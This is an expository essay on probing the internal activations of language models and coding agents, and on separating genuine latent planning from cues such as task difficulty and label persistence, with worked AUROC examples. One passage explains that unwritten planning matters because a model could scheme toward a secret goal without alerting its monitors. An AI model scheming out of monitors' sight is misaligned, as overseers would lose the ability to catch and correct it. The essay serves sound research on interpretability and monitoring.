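# Telling planning apart from cues that predict success in language models

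## What a claim of planning says, and what a probe measures

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it, and the process repeats. This process does not require the model to determine anything beyond the next token in advance. Yet models write rhyming couplets and repair software over dozens of steps, and researchers can often predict from a model's internal state, partway through a task, whether the task will end well. This may be a sign that the model plans, as some researchers believe, but the internal state could also predict success by encoding how easy the task is. A model can encode that a task is easy without representing any later step.

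### Activations and runs

A model's internal state consists of vectors, which are lists of numbers. The model is a stack of layers, and at every token each layer reads a running vector and adds to it. These vectors are the model's activations (papers also call them hidden states, or the residual stream). *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studied two models whose vectors each have 2,048 entries. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. Later tokens can also draw on activations at earlier tokens through attention. An activation can therefore hold information that has no bearing on the next word but takes effect fifty words later, so an unwritten plan is possible in principle.

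An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and reading their output. A run is one complete attempt at the task. It opens with instructions and a task description, then alternates between what the model writes (some reasoning, then a command) and what the tool returns. A prefix is everything in the model's context up to a given point in a run. Silva and colleagues collected 22,714 runs of coding agents. The median run took 52 steps and changed the code twice.

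Suppose such an agent receives a bug report that a date parser rejects 29 February. By step 20, it has read some files, run some tests and made a first edit. Given the activations from step 20, a probe trained to predict success outputs 0.85. At step 31, the agent adds a leap-year check to the validation function, and the run ends with every test passing. What did the activations at step 20 contain that allowed the probe to predict success?

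### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind, and its usual form is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation vector, w holds one weight per entry, b is a constant and p is the predicted probability of the label. If h has 2,048 entries, training adjusts 2,049 numbers to make p high for runs that succeeded and low for runs that failed, and leaves the language model unchanged.

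Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, use a typical method. They replayed the exact tokens of recorded runs through the model that had produced them, cut each run after turn 1, 3, 5 or 10, and took the activation of the last token at four depths of the network. Then they trained a logistic probe on these activations to predict the outcome. They kept all runs of a given task on the same side of the split between training and test data. The data hold ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, so if attempts at one task were on both sides, a probe could identify the task and predict its usual result. The split prevents this, but the probe can still learn the general features of hard tasks.

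A classifier can also memorise its training data, and its score then reflects the classifier more than the model. The common control is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels. When Silva and colleagues did this, their probes' scores fell to chance. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) calls the gap between the real score and the score on such a control the probe's selectivity. Linear probes tend to be much more selective than flexible ones, which is a good reason to stay with them.

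A probe that passes these controls shows that the activations contain information about the outcome, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show that the model uses that information, which Belinkov treats as a main limitation of the method. The probe is trained after the model has finished training, and its task has no necessary connection to the model's. In one experiment that Belinkov describes, researchers trained a model on data where a certain property could not help with the model's task, but a probe could still learn to predict that property from the activations.

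### AUROC by hand

The 0.85 is a score for a single run. Grading the probe takes many runs, and the usual grade is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

Take four test runs. Two succeeded, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failed, with scores of 0.7 and 0.2. That makes 2 × 2 = 4 pairs. The success at 0.9 outranks both failures. The success at 0.6 outranks the failure at 0.2 but not the one at 0.7. Three pairs of four are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. A predictor that gave every run the same score would tie all four pairs and get 0.5, which is chance. (Some studies predict failure instead of success. Reversing both the labels and the scores leaves the number as it was.)

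AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all four scores by ten leaves it at 0.75, so a high AUROC does not mean that runs scored 0.85 succeed 85 per cent of the time. The formula also doesn't restrict which runs are paired, so the two runs can be attempts at the same bug or at two bugs of very different difficulty.

### What counts as planning

Anthropic discussed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". A model could write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it. Both methods can produce the same text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) calls the first method improvisation and the second planning.

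The abstract of *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* contains a deliberately strict definition (a forward pass is one trip through the layers, the calculation behind one token). A model plans only if it has a representation that helps cause two things, the planned word or concept and "a preceding context that licenses it". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, spell this out as two conditions:

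- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce a specific token or concept at least two tokens on.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to produce a context into which that token or concept fits.

Their standard example is a sentence about someone who handles financial records. If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" where it would otherwise write "a", and then makes it write "accountant", both conditions hold. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, a representation of Austin may well be active at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" in any case, so there is no backward planning.

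Nainani and colleagues study features, which are directions in activation space that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out. They apply two criteria to features that are active before the model writes the next token. For future-token encoding, the feature's direction must rank some later token (the target) among the top candidates when passed through the model's output matrix. For precursor influence, subtracting the feature from the activations must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the target, and remove the target from the output. A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. A feature that encodes the target but affects the output only when the model writes the target counts as improvisation. The class "neither" is for features that encode no later token, and "can't say" is for cases such as a target word that is already in the prompt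 or an intervention that turns the output into nonsense.

Both definitions treat planning as causal, but they differ in what they require. Hanna and Ameisen require the earlier words to suit the planned one, whereas Nainani and colleagues require only that the earlier words change. That condition is easier to check by program, but also easier to satisfy by accident, since a clumsy intervention changes many words. Nainani and colleagues' definition is stricter in other respects. It would exclude a plan for a concept that no single token expresses. Read literally, it would also exclude the "accountant" example, because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" that could change.

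Much of the literature uses a weaker standard for planning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, say a model plans its response whenever a probe on the prompt's activations predicts an overall attribute of the response better than chance. Their attributes include the length of the response, the animal that will appear in a story, and whether the answer will be correct. By that standard, the 0.85 at step 20 already counts as evidence of a plan, provided the probe beats chance on other runs. Silva and colleagues define an agent's "latent programming horizon" as the number of steps ahead at which a probe can still predict properties of the code. They describe this as the depth of planning, although they also warn that "decodability is not causality". *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) measures a planning horizon by how well a probe predicts the next eight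 tokens. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measures the strength of planning by the share of variance in future tokens that the activations explain.

Hanna and Ameisen object to all of these results on the grounds that a model's output can be predictable many tokens ahead without a plan, as when it counts 0, 2, 4, 6. They also tested the story animals. When they replaced the activations that the probe had read with those from another prompt, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than one case in ten. They seem right that the probing results don't justify the word "planning". The results may still be useful, because a plan that shapes behaviour has to be represented somewhere, and a probe may be the easiest way to find where.

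Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use separate terms for the two ideas. A "planning-compatible representation" is a place in the network where a probe can read the coming rhyme much better than elsewhere. A "causally active planning site" is a place where swapping in activations from a different couplet redirects the rhyme. The second term corresponds only to forward planning, because it doesn't include a test of the words leading up to the rhyme. *What's the Plan?* uses "implicit planning" to mean choosing the next token to prepare for a predicted later one, and also tests for it by intervening.

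*Explicit foresight* here means planning in the strict sense: a representation of a specific future step or result that also shapes the steps leading to it. For the date parser, at step 20 the agent would have to represent the later leap-year check, and that representation would have to account for some of what the agent does in steps 21 to 30, such as opening the validation function or writing a test for the year 1900. Applying this definition to agents instead of couplets adds two complications. First, the tool outputs of steps 21 to 30 do not exist yet at step 20, and any of them may disrupt the plan. Second, the agent may have already written its plan down ("next I'll check how leap years work"). The plan can then be read in the prefix, so finding it in the activations reveals nothing new.

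### Five explanations for one score

A probe may predict success by detecting that the bug is easy, since the prefix includes the bug report and the activations can reflect what kind of task it is. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by how often the same model had failed at the same task, using nothing from the run itself. This score had an AUROC of 0.945 across runs of many tasks, but exactly 0.500 among runs of the same task. They also cite a predictor that uses only task properties known before the agent starts and reaches 0.841 on tasks it wasn't trained on.

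The first edit may already pass every test by adding a crude exception for 29 February, and the leap-year check at step 31 would then replace working code with better code. Because agents in these datasets rarely change the code, a probe for "the tests will pass at the end" can do well by detecting whether the tests pass now.

A third, even simpler possibility is that the probe detects whether the agent is stuck repeating itself. Agents that are about to fail may repeatedly open the same file or hit the same error. This repetition is in the prefix and leaves traces in the activations, but a script can also count it in the log. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues include counts of repetitions and error words, along with message lengths, among the features they give to predictors with no access to activations.

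The model may also represent that its approach looks promising, much as a chess player can like a position before working out any move. For example, the activations at step 20 may reflect that the error is reproducible and the search has narrowed to one function, which usually leads to success. This is much closer to planning because it concerns the future. Such a representation tracks the value of the prefix, which is the probability that the model will succeed if it continues from there, but it need not contain any particular step.

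Only the last candidate is explicit foresight: the model represents the leap-year check itself.

A cue is any feature of the task or of the run so far that predicts the outcome without representing future steps. The explanations differ in what should happen when the experimenter removes the cue or, in the last case, the represented edit.

| What the probe picks up | How to take it away | What should happen if that is all there is |
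|---|---|---|
| The task is easy | Compare only runs by the same model on the same task | AUROC falls to 0.5 |
| The code already passes | Keep only prefixes whose code still fails the tests | The probe no longer separates bugs that get fixed later from bugs that do not |
| The agent is not repeating itself | Compare runs with equal counts of repeated actions and errors | The probe ranks the matched runs at chance |
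| The approach looks promising | Compare prefixes of equal value | AUROC for success falls to 0.5, and the activations do not reveal which edit is coming |
| The model represents its edit | Delete that representation, or swap in one of a different edit | The agent makes a different edit, and the steps before it change to match |

Several of these can be true at once, in which case removing one cue lowers the score but doesn't bring it to chance. A score that stays above chance after one cue is removed may still depend on another. A fall to chance doesn't prove that the model has no plan, either. The plan may take a form that a linear probe misses, or it may be so closely correlated with the cue that controlling for the cue removes both. For example, a model might foresee its edits mainly on easy bugs.

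A model computes its activations from the prefix, so they cannot contain more information about success than the prefix does. Every success probe therefore performs at chance among prefixes with exactly the same value, meaning the same probability of success, even if the probe decodes a fully worked-out plan. Predicting success cannot distinguish a good plan from a good position. Telling them apart requires either an intervention or a different label, such as which function the agent will edit next.

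### Why the difference matters

People who study hidden goals care about planning because written reasoning is currently one of the main places to catch a model pursuing such a goal. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model that can plan without writing the plan down could scheme, or work towards a secret goal, without alerting the people monitoring it. Nainani and colleagues give a similar reason. If we counted any predictable success as a plan, every set of easy tasks would add to the evidence for that danger.

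People who monitor agents need to know which decisions a probe's score can support. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that knowing how hard a task is helps to decide where to spend computation, or whether to attempt the task at all. But deciding whether to stop a run in progress requires evidence about that run. If the probe had returned 0.15 for the date parser because leap-year bugs are usually hard, an operator who stopped the agent at step 20 would have ended the run eleven steps before the fix.

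## Check whether the future label is already the present one

Suppose the date-parser agent adds its crude exception for 29 February at step 18, and the tests pass from then on. A probe trained to predict from the activations at step 20 whether the code will pass 25 steps later can get this case right just by detecting that the code already passes. Label persistence is the tendency of a label to stay the same from one step to the next. Researchers can check for it using the labels they have already collected, without new runs or interventions.

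The check matters most for the study by Silva, Tu and Monperrus, whose probes predict test results about 25 steps ahead.

### The programming-horizon experiment

Silva and colleagues ran two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on two benchmarks of real software tasks. SWE-Bench-Verified has 500 tasks from Python repositories. SWE-Bench-Pro is harder and covers several programming languages. Both models used the same agent program, mini-swe-agent, with a limit of 100 steps per run. This produced 22,714 runs, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues later reused some of them to compare attempts at the same task.

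Silva and colleagues labeled the code at a given step for four properties: whether it parses, whether it passes the whole test suite, whether it reduces the number of failing tests, and whether it breaks something that used to work. They fitted a logistic probe for each property at each of five layers, and kept all runs of a task on the same side of the train-test split.

The best probe for whether the present code passes the whole test suite had an AUROC of 0.83 on Qwen3.6 and 0.73 on Laguna. Probes on the middle layers did best. On Qwen3.6 and Verified, for example, the score rose from 0.65 at layer 1 to 0.83 at layer 31, then fell to 0.75 at the last layer. Whether the code parses was much harder to predict on Verified, with scores below 0.6. Silva and colleagues attribute this to imbalanced labels, since nearly all the code these models write parses.

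In the horizon experiment, a separate probe for each k from 0 to 50 takes the activation at a token in step t and predicts the property of the code at step t + k. For Laguna and the full test suite, the best layer scored about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro at k = 0. (Laguna's 0.73 above comes from a different test set.) The scores fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 by k = 25, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 up to k = 50.

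Silva and colleagues conclude that the activations encode the outcomes of edits the agent has not yet made. They write that showing the agent uses this information would require steering the activations along the probe's direction and measuring the effect on the next edit, which they leave to future work.

They also applied probes trained on one benchmark to the other without retraining. The probes for full and partial correctness kept an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78, a loss of 0.04 to 0.09, while the probe for parsing fell close to chance. This is good evidence that the correctness probes pick up something general about code rather than a quirk of one benchmark. But the transfer test used labels for the present code, so it supports the claim that the model represents whether its code works now, not the claim about the 25 steps.

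### What shuffled labels rule out

Silva and colleagues' probes scored between 0.500 and 0.507 on shuffled labels, which rules out accidental patterns in the training data as the explanation for the reported scores.

Checks of this kind go back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), a study of probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. As a control, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its label. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent right on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, while a small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could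 have got most of its score by memorising.

Unlike a plain shuffle, their control always gives the same word the same random label. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to give each version of the code one random label and keep it until the next edit, so that the random labels persist as the real ones do. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike anything in natural language. In the coding case, if the test tasks are all new, memorising labels doesn't help, so a probe of any capacity should score 0.5 on this control. A higher score would mean that the split leaks, so the control is useful for testing the split but for little else.

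Neuroscientists have a related problem with recordings that drift slowly over a session. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* warns that two unrelated, slowly changing signals can show a significant correlation because standard tests treat every sample as independent. A coding run has the same problem because thousands of tokens may share one label. Shuffling labels token by token therefore makes the range of results expected by chance look far narrower than it is. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* instead pairs the neural activity of one session with the complete behaviour of another. The equivalent for agents is to give each run the whole label history of a different run, after cutting both to the same length.

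Even the better shuffle doesn't test for persistence, because it breaks every connection between the activations and the future label, including the one that goes through the present label. A probe will beat shuffled labels whether it reads a plan or only the present label. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* similarly argues that a permutation test can show that a neuron's activity varies with some quantity, but that working out what the activity represents is harder.

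A narrower shuffle does separate the two. It permutes the future labels among prefixes whose code passes now, and separately among prefixes whose code fails now. The present label still predicts the future one exactly as well as before, but nothing else in the activations helps predict it. Retraining the probe on these labels shows what score persistence alone can produce, and only the part of the original score above that level needs another explanation.

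### What a reader of the present would score

The level can also be worked out by hand. Call a probe a present-reader if its score depends on whether the code passes now and on nothing else that bears on the future. Let A₀ be its AUROC for the present label. Three assumptions keep the algebra short:

- Half of the prefixes have code that passes now.
- Over k steps, a fraction f of the labels flip, and passes flip as often as failures.
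- Among prefixes with the same present label, the probe's score is unrelated to which ones flip.

AUROC at horizon k compares prefixes that will pass with prefixes that will fail. Under these assumptions, a prefix that will pass also passes now with probability 1 − f, and a prefix that will fail passes now with probability f. That gives four kinds of pair:

| The prefix that will pass | The prefix that will fail | Share of pairs | Chance of correct order |
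|---|---|---|---|
| passes now | fails now | (1 − f)² | A₀ |
| passes now | passes now | f(1 − f) | ½ |
| fails now | fails now | f(1 − f) | ½ |
| fails now | passes now | f² | 1 − A₀ |

In the last row both labels have flipped, so the present-reader's ranking is exactly the wrong way round. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up gives (1 − f)²A₀ + f(1 − f) + f²(1 − A₀), which simplifies to

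AUROC at k = 0.5 + (A₀ − 0.5)(1 − 2f)

The probe's lead over chance is multiplied by 1 − 2f, where f is the fraction of labels that flip. If no labels flip, the score stays at A₀ at every horizon. The score falls to 0.5 if half of them flip, because the present label then carries no information about the future one.

With Laguna's 0.77 on Verified and f = 0.4, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.55. With 0.82 on Pro and f = 0.27, it gives 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.46, or about 0.65. Those are the scores that Silva and colleagues found at 25 steps. The plateaus fit as well:

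| Benchmark | Horizon | Probe's AUROC | Flip rate at which a present-reader matches it | AUROC of the true present label at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Verified | 50 steps | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Pro | 25 steps | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Pro | 50 steps | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

These flip rates are illustrative. They come from solving the formula backwards, and some rate will always fit a single score. Finding the real rates requires counting flips in the labels of the released data.

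The rates are still useful as thresholds. If 40 per cent of the labels on Verified flip within 25 steps, a probe that reads only the present label accounts for the whole score. If the rate is higher, say 48 per cent, such a probe would get only 0.51, and something else must explain the rest of the score. A rate far below 40 per cent would suggest that one of the assumptions is wrong, because the probe for k = 25 could then have scored higher than it did by reading only the present label.

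Label persistence would make the curve fall and then plateau, because labels stop changing once the agent stops editing, so the curve's shape isn't enough to tell whether the model is planning.

### How often labels flip in practice

The median run has only two edits, so most steps in this dataset have the same label as the step before. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) gives more detailed counts for other runs. It saved the code after every agent step and tested each distinct version against the benchmark's hidden tests. Its runs include Laguna-XS.2 on Verified, but with a different agent program (OpenHands) and a limit of 250 steps.

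Among Laguna's runs that reached a correct version, the median first edit came at step 36 and the median first correct version at step 38. The first edit was already correct in 70 per cent of these runs. After the first correct version, the code stayed correct to the end in 84 per cent of them, broke and recovered in 11 per cent, and broke and never recovered in 5 per cent. Successful runs continued for a median of 57 steps after the first correct version, mostly to run tests and reread files. A dataset that labels every step would count that one correct edit 57 times in the median run.

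So labels flip mostly from fail to pass, which breaks the assumption of symmetry. The general formula comes from work on training with wrong labels, and it applies here if we treat the future label as a corrupted copy of the present one. From a result by Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, it follows that

AUROC at k = 0.5 + (A₀ − 0.5)(π − π′)

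where π is the share of future passes that pass now, and π′ is the share of future failures that pass now. This version needs neither balanced labels nor equal flip rates, but it keeps the third assumption. Take 100 prefixes that pass now and 100 that fail. Over the next 25 steps, 5 of the passes break and 40 of the failures become passes. Of the 135 future passes, 95 pass now, so π = 0.70. Of the 65 future failures, 5 pass now, so π′ = 0.08. A present-reader with A₀ = 0.77 then scores 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.63, or about 0.67. Putting the overall flip rate of 45 in 200 into the symmetric formula would have given 0.65.

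Flip rates also depend on the agent program. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, ran Qwen3.6-27B in two such programs. Among runs that a simple rule would have stopped once the agent's own tests had passed, the agent later changed its code in 10 per cent with mini-SWE-agent and 40 per cent with SWE-agent. On a label counted in steps, the same model would therefore look more "foresighted" in mini-SWE-agent only because it changes finished code less often there. Because flip rates vary by program, the OpenHands figures cannot replace a count on the original runs.

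Yang and colleagues' method can supply intermediate labels for a dataset that lacks them. The team replayed the recorded commands in a sandbox without calling the model, saved the code after each command, and ran the hidden tests on every distinct version. The replays or saved snapshots reproduced the recorded final code in 4,009 of 4,012 runs.

### Compare with repeating the present

The simplest remedy is to report the probe's score at each horizon alongside the score of a predictor that repeats the present label. Under the symmetric assumptions, this predictor's AUROC is 1 − f. At the illustrative rates, it scores 0.60 on Verified and 0.73 on Pro at 25 steps. Both scores are higher than the probe's and much harder to beat than the 0.5 of a random guess.

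This baseline is somewhat unfair to the probe, because the baseline gets the present label from the hidden tests, while the probe has to infer it from activations. Two comparisons are fairer. The first scores the probe trained at k = 0 against the labels at k = 25, without retraining. If it does as well as the probe trained for k = 25, then training on the future labels added nothing. The second gives another classifier both the true present label and the activations, and tests whether it predicts the future label on new tasks better than the present label alone does.

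*Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) shows how much such a comparison can change the reading of a score. It tests video models that have a component for predicting what comes next. In 27,000 trials, each model had to pick the true continuation of a clip from eleven candidates, all from the same video, so guessing would succeed 9.1 per cent of the time. Maheshwari also ran each model with the predictor switched off, which amounts to choosing the candidate most like what the model has just seen. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 73.6 per cent with its predictor and 44.4 without. A version of the older V-JEPA 2 scored 43.7 with and 39.6 without. Both models did far better than guessing, but most of the older model's lead comes from the resemblance between one moment and the next. For clips one second ahead, a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 did worse with its predictor (45.2) than without it (50.0).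 Maheshwari recommends reporting the score without the predictor as a baseline for every future-prediction score, and this takes so little work that there is hardly any reason to omit it.

Labels in a single dataset can differ a lot in how often they persist. *From Sight to Foresight* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about what a scene will look like later. Predicting that an object's distance would stay the same was accurate enough for 81.8 per cent of the questions on first-person video but only 34.5 per cent of those on driving. The same prediction for the object's position relative to the viewer was right for 64.3 per cent of the first-person questions and 54.2 per cent of the driving ones. One baseline for a whole study would hide such differences, so each property, benchmark and horizon needs its own.

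The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial system that warns of low blood pressure during surgery, shows what can happen without this comparison. According to *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a meta-analysis put its AUROC at 0.89 for warnings 5 to 15 minutes ahead. But in 100 surgical patients, the index had a rank correlation of 0.99 with current blood pressure, which an anaesthetist can already read off the monitor. Critics trace this to how the developers selected the training data, which led the model to rely heavily on current pressure as a predictor.

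### Score the cases that change

Another remedy is to discard every case in which the label stays the same. There is a precedent in the entity tracking task used in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), where a model reads the contents of seven boxes and a list of operations on them, then must give the final contents. If no operation touches a box, copying its initial contents gives the right answer, so the researchers separate those cases from the ones that require tracking a change.

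In the changed cases that remain for the probes, every case that will pass fails now, and every case that will fail passes now. A present-reader with A₀ = 0.77 therefore ranks them backwards and scores 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, and a perfect present-reader scores 0. A probe that scores 0.5 on these cases has done much better than a present-reader, so it must be using some other information, even though its score looks useless. A score above 0.5 means that the other information affects the ranking more than the present label does.

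The cases where the label changes can be unbalanced. If agents rarely break working code, the test compares many repairs with a few breakages, and the result depends heavily on those few. Holding the present label fixed avoids this. The test then takes only prefixes whose code fails now and measures whether the probe ranks those that will pass in 25 steps above those that will still fail. A probe that only reads whether the code passes now scores 0.5 here, so 0.5 again means chance.

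Even then, code that "fails now" may be close to passing or far from it. One version of the date parser may fail a single test because of a missing bracket, and another may fail twenty. A probe that detects nearly correct code will predict which failures soon turn into passes, even if the model doesn't represent any edit. This breaks the third assumption behind the formula, and it would raise the score above the persistence level even though the probe detects only the current state of the code. Matching prefixes on the number of failing tests removes much of the problem but leaves a smaller sample.

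### Tie the label to the next edit

A label taken 25 steps ahead mixes different situations. If the agent makes no edits in those steps, the label describes the code it already has. If it makes three, the label describes the code after the third. Silva and colleagues describe predicting the outcomes of future edits, and a label that matches this would be whether the code passes after the next edit. The horizon is then the number of steps left before that edit.

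Predicting whether the first edit will be correct gives the cleanest version of this test. Before that edit, every run has the original code, which fails the benchmark's tests by design, so the present label is the same for all prefixes and can't help a probe tell them apart. In Cim and colleagues' Laguna runs on Verified, the agent solved 56 per cent of the tasks. Combined with their other figures, this implies that about 41 per cent of all runs had a correct first edit, so the two outcomes are reasonably balanced. The median number of steps before the first edit was 36, which leaves room to test a horizon of 25 steps.

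The analysis has to exclude the tokens in which the agent writes the edit, since by then the new code is in the prefix. It should also calculate error margins over edits or runs, not tokens, because all the prefixes leading up to one edit share one label. For later edits, the next result may well be the same as the present one, so the analysis still needs to compare its predictions with a baseline that repeats the present result.

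A probe that predicts the first edit's outcome 25 steps ahead would be much stronger evidence than the present curves. Its accuracy couldn't be explained by the test result staying the same over those steps, but the probe could still be detecting that the bug is easy.

### Long horizons leave out short runs

A step can have a label 50 steps ahead only if the run continues for at least 50 more steps. The main horizon experiment therefore leaves out all runs shorter than 50 steps and the last 50 steps of every other run. This keeps 40 to 60 per cent of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Silva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a maximum horizon of 15 steps, which keeps 90 to 99 per cent of the runs, and again found that scores rise steadily as the edit approaches. This supports the curve up to 15 steps for nearly all runs, but the part from 15 to 50 steps is based only on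 runs of at least 50 steps.

Applying the 50-step rule at every k keeps the sample the same along the curve, so the fall cannot come from runs dropping out. When each checkpoint uses whatever runs are left, the sample changes. In one dataset that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, 79,929 runs were available after two turns but only 35,554 after twenty. To compare early checkpoints, they used a fixed group of runs that all reached at least ten turns.

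A fixed sample can still differ from the full data. Long runs fail more often than short ones, so length is a cue, and the share of passing labels in the sample may not match the share in the full data. The runs here also stop at 100 steps, so a prefix with 50 steps after it must come from the first 50. If Laguna makes its first edit about as late in these runs as it did under OpenHands, many of those prefixes come from before any edit. Their present label is always "fail", the labels as a whole are far from balanced, and a probe could predict much of the present label by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Reporting scores separately for prefixes before and after the first edit would show how much each group contributes to the 0.77 and to the plateau.

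## Compare runs of the same task

Researchers can test whether a probe only detects that a task is easy by having the same agent attempt the task several times and checking whether the probe ranks the successful attempts above the failed ones. The task is the same in every attempt, so detecting that it is easy doesn't help the probe rank them.

### One hundred pairs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from Django, a Python web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times. It solved django-10914 (the easy task) nine times and django-10973 (the hard task) once. Suppose a predictor of failure ignores the runs and gives each one its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. With ten failures and ten successes, there are 100 pairs to rank:

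| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Scores | Correct pairs (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard task | easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.9 against 0.1 | 81 |
| easy task | hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 against 0.9 | 0 |
| easy task | easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | tied at 0.1 | 4.5 |
| hard task | hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | tied at 0.9 | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.900. Only 18 of the pairs compare two attempts at the same task, and the predictor gives both attempts the same score in each of these pairs, so its within-task AUROC is 0.500.

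The general formula comes from splitting the pairs in the same way. Let F_u and S_u be the numbers of failed and successful runs of task u, and F and S the totals. There are F × S pairs, and the sum of F_u × S_u over all tasks counts those that compare runs of the same task. Call the share of same-task pairs w. AUROC is an average over pairs, so it is also the weighted average of its two parts:

pooled = w × within + (1 − w) × between, where w = Σ F_u S_u / (F × S)

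For the Django tasks, w is 0.18 and the between-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, as before.

w shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. If every task has the same number of attempts, w can't exceed 1 divided by the number of tasks. For 500 tasks that limit is 0.002, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured 0.00068 for Laguna's runs. At that value, if a probe went from chance to perfect at ranking runs of the same task, but ranked runs of different tasks as before, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

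Information about how a run is going raises pooled AUROC, because it also helps a predictor rank runs of different tasks. But a pooled score doesn't show whether the ranking came from that information or from task difficulty, unless the score is higher than perfect information about difficulty could produce. For the Django tasks, that limit is 0.90 if the observed success rates are the true ones.

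Estimating the ceiling from data is awkward because each run's outcome counts toward its own task's failure rate. The usual remedy is to score each run by the failure rate of the task's other attempts. On the easy Django task, this gives the one failure a score of 0 and the nine successes 1/9 each, so the failure ranks below all the successes. The same happens on the hard task. Pooled AUROC falls to 0.81 and within-task AUROC to 0, although the predictor still uses nothing from the run itself. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore leave the run out for pooled scores and use the plain average for within-task scores.

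Whether to include the run or leave it out matters most when there are few attempts. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with about four attempts per task, the median ceiling was 0.954 with the run included and 0.855 with it left out. The true value is probably between the two, so a monitor that scores 0.90 may or may not have beaten it.

### Most of the score comes from the task

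Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues assembled repeated attempts from four public sources:

- 80,036 runs of SWE-agent with three Llama 3 models
- 67,074 runs of OpenHands with one large Qwen model
- 6,834 runs by 17 models on LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains
- 10,000 of the runs that Silva and colleagues collected with Laguna and Qwen3.6

They treat two runs as comparable only if both the task and the model are the same. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows why the model matters. The paper predicts success from an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. When every task was given the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715, purely because some agents are better than others. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUROC to 0.806, even though this predictor cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

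In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data, more than 99.93 per cent of the pairs compare different tasks or different models. On LiveClawBench, where both vary, most of the predictable difference came from the tasks. A predictor given only the domain and the benchmark's difficulty tier reached 0.826, while one given only the model's identity reached 0.568.

The pooled and within-task scores of their predictors were far apart:

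| Predictor | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the model on the task | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour in the first 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour in the first 2 to 20 turns | OpenHands | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| Behaviour in the early turns | LiveClawBench | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |
| Automata, a published monitor, after 1 turn | SWE-agent | 0.565 | 0.507 |
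| EarlyEval, a published monitor, before the agent acts | OpenHands | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

The EarlyEval row is the clearest case, since the monitor scored 0.72 before the run began. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task.

They also measured how much a run improves prediction once the task's history is known. On LiveClawBench, the failure rate in a model's other attempts at the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding features from the entire current run, including its end, raised that to 0.923.

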